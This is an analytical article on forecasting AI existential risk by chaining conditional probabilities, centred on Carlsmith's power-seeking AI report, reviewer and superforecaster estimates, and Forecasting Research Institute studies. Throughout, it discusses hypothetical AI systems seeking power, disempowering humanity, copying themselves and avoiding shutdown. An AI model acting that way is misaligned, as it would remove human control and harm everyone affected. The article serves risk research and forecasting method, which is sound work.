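| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
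| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith includes the last step because someone might expect AI systems to create a good future after taking over. He thinks such a future is unlikely to make up for a loss of power that people never chose.

He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that skip one of the steps, and he asks readers to treat all the numbers as rough. When he tried low and high guesses for each step, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

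In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new numbers for the steps. Faster progress in AI would not explain all of that rise, because even if APS systems and strong incentives to build them were both certain, the other four steps would multiply to only 9.9%. He probably also raised his probability for one of the later steps or gave more weight to routes to catastrophe that the six steps don't cover.

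### Carlsmith's worries about his own method

Carlsmith has the same three worries about his chain of premises as critics of the multiple-stage fallacy. He may update too little on the earlier premises, he may be reluctant to give very high probabilities, and catastrophe could happen even if a premise is false.

He answers that a short argument, or a direct forecast of the conclusion, can hide how many things have to happen. Finding a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better.

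As a partial check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%, for a product of 4.6%. He also reversed both versions to list reasons why things would be fine, such as a 35% chance that nobody can build APS systems by 2070. Every number in the reversed versions is 100% minus the original one, so the overall answer can't change. Carlsmith had tried to make all the versions consistent, and he doubted that the exercise did much to remove bias because he was so used to thinking in terms of the six premises. His doubt seems right, since agreement between versions that one person has adjusted to fit one another is weak evidence that any of them is accurate.

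Carlsmith has a better defence against the worry that his steps miss some routes to catastrophe. Almost any story in which AI takes over includes a capable system, enormous damage and a permanent loss of human power. A catastrophe might skip only the other two steps, strong incentives and the difficulty of building safe systems. Someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, or people might blunder even though safe systems were easy to build. Carlsmith doubts that such cases make up more than half of the risk. If they made up half, his 2021 total would have been about 10%.

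### Twelve reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked outside experts to review a draft and give their own probabilities. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects their answers. The reviewers could give an overall probability that differed from the product of their probabilities for each step.

| Reviewer | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Product | Stated overall |
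|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 1.7% | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% | 9% |
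| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |

Two more reviewers gave probabilities for all six steps. One reviewer's probabilities multiplied to 11%, and the same reviewer gave an overall estimate of 12%. The other assigned 0.1% to step 3 and 0.5% to step 5, and ended at 0.00002%. An anonymous computer scientist skipped a step and gave an overall estimate of less than 0.001%.

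Apart from Kokotajlo's, the overall figures match the products to within rounding. These reviewers either multiplied and reported the result or adjusted the step probabilities until the product felt right. Either way, the overall figure is not an independent check on the multiplication.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who raised the multiple-stage fallacy in his review, gave an overall estimate of 65%, although his steps multiply to 44%. Routes to catastrophe that the steps leave out would have to be very common to explain the difference. He gave a 23% chance that nobody can build APS systems by 2070, and a catastrophe of this kind could hardly happen in that case. For the total to reach 65%, a catastrophe would have to follow in about 64% of the cases where APS systems can be built but one of his later steps fails. It seems more likely that he thought his answers for the steps were too low.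 For his steps to multiply to 65%, the last five would have to average about 97% each, and he gave them about 89% on average.

Eli Lifland, another forecaster, reported 30% for the chain but 35% to 40% for any kind of existential catastrophe from AI. Both figures can be right because the larger one covers more events.

#### The same person with three steps and with six

Nate Soares reviewed the report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). Using Carlsmith's three-step version, he gave the steps 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He guessed that six steps would give him a lower answer and tested this with quick numbers rounded to the nearest 5%. They were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%.

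Adding three steps lowered Soares's estimate from 77% to 69%, as the multiple-stage fallacy predicts. But Soares is only one person, he expected the result, and rounding affects the numbers. He knew about the fallacy and still thought both products were too low. The drop is also small compared with his disagreement with Carlsmith, who got about 5% with either version.

Soares also disputed Carlsmith's conditional probability for step 5. He thinks few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so step 4 should make step 5 much more likely. Carlsmith found this plausible and had been thinking of raising his estimate for step 5 for that reason. Doubling it from 40% to 80% would double the product of his estimates to about 10%.

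### Twenty-one superforecasters

Open Philanthropy also recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment, whose superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own probabilities. Twenty-one of them worked alone in September 2022, and Good Judgment classed ten of these as AI experts. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined in, and everyone could update their probabilities in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports the results.

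| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, 2022 (median) | Superforecasters, May 2023 (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, APS systems possible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Step 2, strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Step 3, safe systems much harder | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Step 4, a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Step 5, humanity loses power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Step 6, this is a catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
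| Product of the figures above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Stated overall | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The median overall estimate was a third of the product of the medians in 2022 and about five times the product in 2023. The 2023 gap looks like the error that critics of multiplication expect, but if multiplying had caused it, the 2022 gap should have been in the same direction.

The way the figures combine different people's answers is enough to produce gaps of this size. Twenty of the superforecasters gave all six numbers in 2022, and the median of their individual products was 0.14%. Multiplying the median answers for the steps gave 0.9%, more than six times as much, and neither figure involves a separate overall judgment. Different forecasters doubted different steps, and the medians hid those doubts, as in the example of Ana, Ben and Chloe. The effect was similar for the earlier group of reviewers.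 Ten of them gave six numbers, counting Soares's quick ones, and the median of their products was 6%, while the product of their medians was 13%.

#### Did multiplying differ from a direct estimate?

The survey asked each superforecaster whether the product of their answers was significantly higher or lower than their direct estimate. Seventeen of the 21 published an overall figure that we can compare with their product, and thirteen of these figures match it to within rounding. One of the thirteen is 0.000009%, which the forecaster almost certainly got by multiplying rather than by estimating directly.

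The other four people gave these figures:

| Superforecaster | Product of the six steps | Stated overall |
|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |

Three of the four gave an overall estimate higher than the product of their step estimates, but poor conditioning doesn't explain the two largest gaps. AI expert 4 gave step 1 a 67.5% chance and step 6 a 6% chance if all the earlier steps happened. Even if steps 2 to 5 were certain, all six steps together would have only about a 4% chance, so the stated 5% is impossible for that event. The same calculation gives a maximum of 9% for AI expert 9, who stated 15%. These two experts either counted catastrophes that fall outside the six steps or gave inconsistent answers.

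Of the remaining two people, one gave an overall figure nearly twice the product and the other a figure a quarter lower. Two people are too few to show a bias in either direction, and the thirteen matching answers again do not provide an independent check.

#### A second pair of questions

The superforecasters also gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that loss of control over it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Those figures multiply to 2.4%, compared with 1% for Carlsmith's six steps. The two results don't conflict, because the AGI questions allow another 130 years for the catastrophe and don't require the particular steps in Carlsmith's chain. They also use a different definition of the technology. The same group gave APS systems an 80% chance of being possible by 2070, twice their figure for AGI.

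So a reader could quote 0.2%, 1% or 2.4% as the superforecasters' view. The 0.2% and 1% figures come from different ways of combining people's answers, while the 1% and 2.4% figures are forecasts of different events.

#### Where the disagreement is

The step-by-step estimates show where Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree, which their overall estimates alone do not. The product of the superforecasters' 2023 medians is twice his for the first three steps but about a fiftieth of his for the last three. Most of that last gap comes from step 5, because the superforecasters thought people would probably contain AI systems even after a trillion-dollar disaster.

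Carlsmith considers step 6 mainly an ethical question, on which he sees less reason to defer to forecasters. Replacing their 40% for that step with his 95% would raise the product of their medians only from 0.2% to 0.5%.

He did not move far towards their view. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how much weight to give their forecasts about the distant future, where they have less of a track record. But the results, together with other outside evidence, such as the fact that markets were not pricing in explosive economic growth from AI, made him somewhat more sceptical of his own estimate.

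### Does survival need many things to go right?

Soares's main objection to the method concerns which outcome is broken into a long list of steps. Someone who tries to be reasonably uncertain by giving each step about 50% gets 1.6% with six steps and 12.5% with three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the number of steps.

Soares thinks reversing the chain doesn't help, because humanity then survives if any one of six things goes right, and six probabilities of 50% give a 98% chance of survival. He would rather see a list of things that must all happen for humanity to survive. His example requires that there are at least 20 years to prepare, that the alignment problem (how to avoid misaligned AI) turns out to be fairly easy, and that researchers take alignment seriously and are competent at it. Someone trying to be cautious might give these 50%,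 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares says these aren't his own numbers. They show that someone with equally moderate opinions about each item can put the chance of catastrophe near 5% or near 78%, depending on whether they list the requirements for catastrophe or for survival.

Carlsmith found the example helpful but questioned whether survival needs all three conditions. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If survival has a 40% chance when at least one of the three is missing, the total chance of survival is 22.5% + (0.4 × 77.5%) = 53.5%, more than twice the product.

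Carlsmith's steps end in a catastrophe by definition, so the product of their probabilities, if well judged, is a lower bound on the risk. Soares's product is an upper bound on survival only if each item is necessary, which is hard to know about a situation that nobody has experienced. Carlsmith's logic is therefore safer, even if his numbers are wrong. Soares's list is still useful because it helps people consider what must be true for the future to go well, and their answers may change the probabilities they give to Carlsmith's steps.

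Carlsmith also thinks that some events are more conjunctive than others. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, it is right to consider the parts separately and multiply their probabilities. An argument should have as many steps as there are separate things to be unsure about, and a factor that affects several steps should become a step itself. In Silver's forecast, "Trump is a really effective campaigner" might have been a better first step than any single stage of the contest. Carlsmith thinks his own argument needs at least three claims, about whether AI arrives, whether alignment is hard and whether people fail to cope, and that someone could reasonably doubt each for different reasons.

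Lifland's objection is close to Soares's. He compares the problem to a strategy board game, in which good players aim for positions they could confidently win from. He would ask how likely the world is to reach a state in which nobody deploys an AI system that takes power from humanity. Asking about each step to catastrophe can lead people to picture one system or one company and forget how many others might make the same mistake. For example, if ten companies each had an independent 10% chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would do so is about 65%, but someone picturing a typical company would say 10%.

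Carlsmith agreed that such a state is important and that his report could have stressed it more. He did not want to take on the question of whether the future goes well, because it also covers deliberate misuse of AI, unrelated disasters and mediocre outcomes. Lifland accepted that unrelated disasters were outside the project, but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

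### Correlations between the reviewers' answers

Reviewers who gave a high probability to one step usually gave high probabilities to the others. Among the ten who gave six numbers, the rank correlation between answers to step 3 and step 5 is 0.95, where 1 means that both steps rank the reviewers in the same order. Some readers of the reviews see such correlations as a sign that people underestimate how much the steps depend on one another.

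The correlations compare different people, so they can't show whether any one reviewer conditioned properly. Suppose one reviewer trusts governments to handle a crisis and another doesn't. Even if both conditioned perfectly on the earlier steps, the distrustful one would still give higher probabilities throughout. To check a reviewer's conditioning, we would need that reviewer's unconditional answers as well as the conditional ones, or a separate estimate of the overall probability.

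The pattern is also weaker among the superforecasters. For the twenty who gave all six numbers, the rank correlation between steps 3 and 5 is about 0.25, which could easily arise by chance in a group that small. Perhaps the earlier reviewers included more people with a settled general view of AI risk.

Correlations between people do matter to a reader who can't tell which reviewer to believe. Suppose the reader gives each of the ten reviewers an equal chance of being right. Each step that happens is evidence for the reviewers who expected it, so the reader should give them more weight at the next step. After four steps have happened, this reweighting raises the probability of step 5 from 57%, the plain average, to 81%. With this reweighting, the whole chain has a probability of 17%, which is also the average of the ten products. Averaging the reviewers' answers to each step and multiplying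 the averages gives only 7.6%, because it leaves out the reweighting.

This reader's estimate would therefore be too low by a factor of about two because it ignores the dependence, even if every reviewer had conditioned perfectly. The same calculation for the twenty superforecasters gives 0.9% without the dependence and 1.5% with it. But neither 17% nor 1.5% is a good estimate of the risk. Two-thirds of the 17% comes from Soares and Kokotajlo, so inviting one more pessimist or sceptic would have changed it considerably.

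### Ten steps to transformative AI by 2043

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders used a longer chain in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). Their subject was the arrival of AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, not a catastrophe. The blogger niplav (2024) lists their paper with Kaufman's cryonics estimate and Carlsmith's report as examples of forecasting by multiplication. They gave these probabilities, each conditional on the earlier ones:

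| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running a system that matches one human costs under $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't prevent it | 90% |
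| War doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't prevent it | 90% |
| Severe economic depression doesn't prevent it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. In May 2023 Good Judgment's superforecasters gave a 12% chance that AGI would exist by the same year, which is thirty times as high. Much of that difference may come from the definitions, since a system could count as AGI but cost too much, or have too few robots available, to do most of the world's work.

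The last five steps make sense only if the probabilities for the first five assume no disruption. Otherwise the estimate counts the same obstacles twice, as with the builder and the strike. The last five probabilities multiply to 38%, so leaving them out would raise the total to 1.1%.

Since 2023, AI has improved quickly at intellectual work, which bears most directly on the first two steps. If both were now certain, the other eight would still multiply to 1.7%. Someone who updated only those two numbers would hardly change their conclusion.

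That would be a mistake if the early steps had seemed unlikely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave the first two steps a joint chance of 24%. If both happen well before 2043, people who expected faster progress deserve more trust about robots, chips and costs too, and more time remains for those steps. How much to raise the other eight probabilities is a matter of judgment. For the product of all ten to reach even 10%, they would have to average about 79%.

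One online critic argued that a person with a 90% chance of not underestimating the first step, 80% for the second and so on down to 50% for the sixth has only an 8% chance of getting the whole model right. The critic uses the same method they object to, multiplying six probabilities without considering that someone who judges one conditional probability well is likely to judge the next one well too, or that overestimating one step can offset underestimating another.

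## How to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe, or check someone else's

A forecaster can estimate the probability of AI catastrophe by several methods that tend to err in different directions. The gaps between the answers then show which judgments need another look. The procedure has eight steps:

1. Fix one event and one date, and use them in every question. Otherwise two answers may differ only because they answer different questions.
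2. Ask for the probability of the whole event first, as a percentage and then as "1 in X". Someone who has just multiplied a chain of steps can hardly give a separate overall judgment, and the two formats can produce very different numbers.
3. Ask for a chain of three or four steps that would together bring the event about, wording each one "Suppose you have learned that the earlier steps happened". People revise their beliefs more after learning something than after merely supposing it, and a short chain gives hedged answers less chance to accumulate.
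4. Ask for the things that must go right for humanity to survive, each given the ones before it. Hedging makes a chain of likely steps too improbable, so here it inflates the risk of catastrophe, while in a chain leading to catastrophe it usually lowers it.
5. List the separate routes to catastrophe, with an "anything else" entry, and ask for the probability of each. A single chain describes only one route.
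6. Calculate the probability of catastrophe that each set of answers implies, and show the forecaster the results together. Few people can do this arithmetic in their heads.
7. Return to the answers behind the largest gap and change any that the forecaster no longer believes. Averaging straight away would hide a mistake that one more question might uncover.
8. Report all the numbers, from before and after the revision. Readers can then see how much the estimate depends on the method.

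### Wording the event and the first question

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of discussion between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. At the end, the sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, and the worried group's was 20%. The sceptics' median for AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period was 1%, about eight times as high as their figure for existential catastrophe, and the worried group's was 32%.

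The period an estimate covers matters as much as the event. Both groups also considered a wider set of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the population and very low well-being. The sceptics' medians were 7.6% for the years before 2100, 12% for the following century and 20% for the eight centuries after that. The worried group's were 35%, 3% and 1%. Most of the disagreement was therefore about timing, which a question without a date would not have shown.

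People can misunderstand even a precise definition. In this project, existential catastrophe included a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year for a million years. One sceptic raised an estimate from 0.1% to 0.3%, partly after realising that a collapse before 2100 would count even if extinction came later. The sceptic then worked out that an economy that small would mean at least 85% of people had died, and lowered the estimate to 0.2%. It helps to spell out such consequences before asking for numbers.

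The institute also interviewed people about AI risk one at a time. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, advise interviewers to get the overall probability first and to press for a single number, which the interviewers can describe as rough. An answer that begins "if we do nothing" doesn't give the overall probability, because it is conditional.

If a forecaster's percentage and odds differ greatly, the forecaster shouldn't just keep the answer in the more familiar format. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, speaking personally, guessed that the format affects experts and superforecasters less than it affected college graduates, because experts have usually thought about the subject already and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in the podcast interview *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris,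 2024) that researchers don't know how to ask for forecasts of improbable events. It is sensible to show the forecaster events with known chances across the whole range, since a list of only very rare events might lower the estimate.

### Which parts researchers have tested

Nobody has tested the whole procedure. The table separates the parts that have experimental support from those that rest on reasoning.

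| Part of the procedure | Basis |
|---|---|
| One event and one date | Logic: two estimates are comparable only if they concern the same event |
| Percentages and odds | Experiments show that the answers can differ enormously, but not which format is more accurate |
| "Suppose you have learned" | Experiments found that people revise less when they suppose, but nobody has tested whether this wording helps |
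| Naming the routes | Experiments with fault trees and medical cases show that people neglect routes nobody names; an "other" entry only partly solves this |
| Showing people what their answers imply | People can usually remove the inconsistencies, but their new answers aren't necessarily more accurate |
| Whole first, three or four steps, the survival chain, and the method for setting the final range | Reasoned advice |

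Some of the evidence about inconsistencies comes from the adversarial collaboration. For each of many possible events, participants gave its probability, the probability of catastrophe, and the probability of catastrophe if the event happened. Rosenberg and colleagues used these answers to calculate the implied probability of catastrophe if the event didn't happen. If the result was negative, the answers were incoherent, and the participant could change them. Only six of 647 sets of answers remained incoherent. The researchers discarded another seven, which were probably mistakes because they implied that catastrophe would be impossible or certain if the event didn't happen.

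*Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* suggests a similar check for routes to catastrophe. If someone puts the risk of extinction from biological causes at 1% and from natural pandemics at 0.8%, the questioner can point out that this makes natural pandemics 80% of the biological risk. Many people would then want to change one of the numbers.

The weakest part of the method is getting conditional forecasts from people. McCaslin and colleagues found that forecasters often gave incoherent answers at first, and they say there is little experimental evidence about how best to ask.

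### Choosing steps that would change minds

Discussion alone may not help much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters argued for four months without substantially changing each other's views. A forecaster can learn more by finding out which events would change an estimate, and by how much.

McCaslin and colleagues looked for such events by building conditional trees, which are diagrams that branch on whether each of several events happens and give the probability of the final outcome at the end of each branch. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee named an event that might happen by 2030 and would raise their estimate of the probability of extinction from AI. The interviewee then did the same for later dates, usually 2050 and 2070,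 assuming the earlier events had happened.

Each event had to be at least 10% likely, because an event that almost certainly won't happen is unlikely to change anyone's mind. Suppose a forecaster's estimate of catastrophe is 12%. If an event with a 25% chance would raise it to 20%, the event's absence would lower it to 9.3%, and the estimate should move by 4 percentage points on average. An event with a 1% chance that would raise the estimate to 60% should move it by only about 1 point on average. McCaslin and colleagues use a more elaborate measure that gives large movements more weight.

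The interviews led to 75 forecasting questions. When eight superforecasters judged a selection of them, the ones about events by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. The highest-rated question for 2030 was whether AI systems would block many people from voting, travelling or using their money. But its score among the superforecasters depended heavily on one person, who gave this a 0.5% chance and said the event would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. With so few people, the ranking of individual questions is unreliable.

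A forecaster multiplies the probabilities along a chain of required steps, but a conditional tree requires doing this for every branch and adding the results, including branches where some of the events never happen. Seven superforecasters used a tree covering all sixteen combinations of four events. On average, they gave a 2.8% chance that AI would cause over a million deaths without an effective response and that extinction-level pathogens would become feasible. They put the risk of extinction from AI at 6.2% if both happened. Multiplying those two figures gives 0.18%, less than a fifth of the 0.94% total for all the branches, so treating the two events as required steps would have missed most of the risk.

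Working through the branches may also change a forecaster's overall estimate. Two of the seven had raised theirs since an earlier survey, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues say that either the exercise or events in the intervening months could explain this. In the adversarial collaboration, a sceptic worked through Carlsmith's six steps and got about a hundredth of their own overall estimate. They then cut the overall estimate from 0.2% to 0.1%, admitting that they had rounded up earlier, partly because they disliked forecasting 0%. Three people are too few to establish a pattern, but the two increases fit the experiments on unpacking, and the decrease fits the arguments about multiplying.

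The participants in the adversarial collaboration also looked for events by 2030 that would narrow their disagreement. One of the best was that METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The worried group's median probability for this was 25% and the sceptics' was 1%. The sceptics said that such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, and the worried group would become less worried if it didn't happen. But they expected the answer to reduce the gap in a typical pair of one worried participant and one sceptic only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

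Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. A chain meant to explain their disagreement should therefore have few steps about whether powerful AI will exist and more about when it arrives, whether it develops dangerous goals and how well society responds. The Forecasting Research Institute says it didn't ask how the possible events depend on one another, so the project doesn't show how anyone would react if several happened.

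A reader who commented on the institute's summary noticed a different omission. The worried group began explaining its position by saying that many things must go right to avoid extinction, but the sceptics left this out when they summarised the worried group's views. Asking everyone for the chain of events needed for survival, as well as the chain leading to catastrophe, would reveal such a difference.

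### One forecaster's answers

Maya, an invented forecaster, estimates the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation before 2100. She says 12%, but when asked for odds she says 1 in 20, which is 5%.

Her chain has four steps. She gives a 0.6 chance that some AI systems will become able to take power from humanity, a 0.5 chance that some of them try, a 0.4 chance that people fail to stop them and a 0.25 chance that the result is extinction or permanent collapse. The product is 3%.

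She then names five things that must go right:

- AI systems reliably do what their makers intend.
- Companies test them properly.
- Governments enforce limits on dangerous ones.
- Nobody uses AI to build a weapon that could kill everyone.
- Rival countries avoid a war over AI.

She gives each a 0.85 chance. The product is 44%, which seems to leave a 56% chance of catastrophe.

Finally, she lists routes to catastrophe. She gives 5% to AI systems taking power, 4% to people using AI to make a weapon, 2% to accidents in systems that society depends on and 3% to anything else, for a total of 14%.

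#### Following up the gaps

Maya's 3% is lower than her 12% because her chain covers only AI systems taking power. Her other three routes add up to 9%, which accounts for the whole difference. Her estimates for AI systems taking power still differ, at 3% from the chain and 5% on her list.

To check whether she is conditioning properly, the questioner asks what she would have learned if AI systems had tried to take power. She answers that safety methods must have failed and that companies had probably ignored warnings. She therefore raises the probability that people fail to stop the systems from 0.4 to 0.5. If people did fail, the systems would have to be very capable, so she raises the last step from 0.25 to 0.35. The product becomes 5%, which matches her list.

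She judged the other routes one at a time, which tends to inflate small probabilities. The questioner asks her to put them on one list with "no catastrophe", make the total 100% and check each figure as odds. She lowers the weapon to 2%, because 1 in 25 now seems too high, and accidents to 0.5%, because few accidents could kill everyone. She lowers "anything else" to 1.5%. The total for catastrophe is now 9%, so if a catastrophe happened, there would be a 1 in 6 chance that it came by a route she hadn't named. She finds that plausible.

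The 56% is the probability that at least one of her five conditions fails. The world might survive poor testing, for example, if AI systems turned out to be easy to control. If a failure led to catastrophe about 22% of the time, the 56% would be consistent with her original 12%. When asked for the probability of each condition given that the earlier ones hold, she gives 0.85, 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.95, so there is a 37% chance that at least one fails. She puts the chance of catastrophe in that case at 25%, so her overall estimate is 9%. This assumes humanity is safe if all five hold.

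| Method | First answers | Revised answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole, as a percentage | 12% | 8% |
| Whole, as odds | 1 in 20 (5%) | 1 in 12 (8%) |
| Chain, for AI taking power only | 3% | 5% |
| Things that must go right | 56% chance that at least one fails | 37% × 25% = 9% |
| Sum of routes | 14% | 9% |

#### Setting the range

The revised answers agree closely, but Maya had seen the other numbers when she gave them, so the agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. To get a final range, the questioner asks Maya how far she could reasonably move the answers she is least sure of. She says the last step of her chain could be between 0.15 and 0.5, which gives a total of about 6% to 12% after adding the 4% for the other routes. She also thinks the chance of catastrophe after a failed condition could be between 10% and 40%. Varying both answers gives a total of about 4% to 15%.

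She reports 9%, with a range of 4% to 15%, along with her first answers. Her original 5% and 12% fall inside the range, while the 3% and 56% fall outside it because neither was an estimate of the whole event. The range shows how much her answer depends on her least certain judgments, but it doesn't cover mistakes that affect all her methods, such as a wrong idea of what AI systems will be able to do.

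### Diagnosing a pattern of gaps

The table lists other patterns a questioner may find. One of its checks comes from a sceptic in the adversarial collaboration, who had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.000001%. The sceptic thought there was a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change this estimate, almost certainly upwards, and concluded that it was already too low. A coherent forecaster's expected future estimate equals the present one, so the expected rises and falls should balance.

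| Pattern | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Chain far below the whole; other routes large | The chain covers only one route | Ask how likely a catastrophe is if the chain fails |
| Chain far below the whole; other routes small | Hedged steps, poor conditioning or an inflated overall figure | Ask what the earlier steps would teach the forecaster, then ask for the whole again as odds |
| Chain above the whole | Incoherent answers, or a chain that doesn't guarantee the event | Check the definition, then change a step or the whole |
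| Survival chain implies far more risk than the whole | Some conditions aren't necessary, or the forecaster treated them as unrelated | Ask how likely survival is if one fails |
| Routes add up to more than the whole | Inflated small probabilities, overlap or an overall figure that is too low | Put all the routes on one list, then ask how often two would happen together |
| Routes add up to less than the whole | Unnamed routes, or an inflated overall figure | Ask how likely it is that a catastrophe would come by an unnamed route |
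| Percentage and odds differ by a factor of ten or more | No settled opinion | Compare both with events of known probability, and report both |
| Everything agrees at the first attempt | The forecaster calculated one answer from another | Ask how they reached each number |
| The forecaster expects mostly upward revisions | The present estimate is too low | Ask for the average of the estimates they expect to hold later |

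### Judging a published number

A reader usually can't question the person who made an estimate, but the published account may answer these questions:

- What event and date does the number cover? An estimate of extinction by 2100 should be lower than one that includes permanent disempowerment at any time.
- Did the forecaster give the overall figure separately, before multiplying the steps? If not, its agreement with the product is no check on either.
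- Is each step conditional on all the earlier ones, and does the author explain how success at those steps changes the later probabilities? A statement that the steps are conditional is weaker evidence than an explanation of one revised number.
- Which routes did the author leave out? This matters most when the total is very low.
- How did the author combine different people's answers? Multiplying the median for each step can give a number that nobody in the group believes.
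- Who were those people? The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. That record gives little reason to dismiss either group's estimate, though accuracy over three years may not carry over to 2100.
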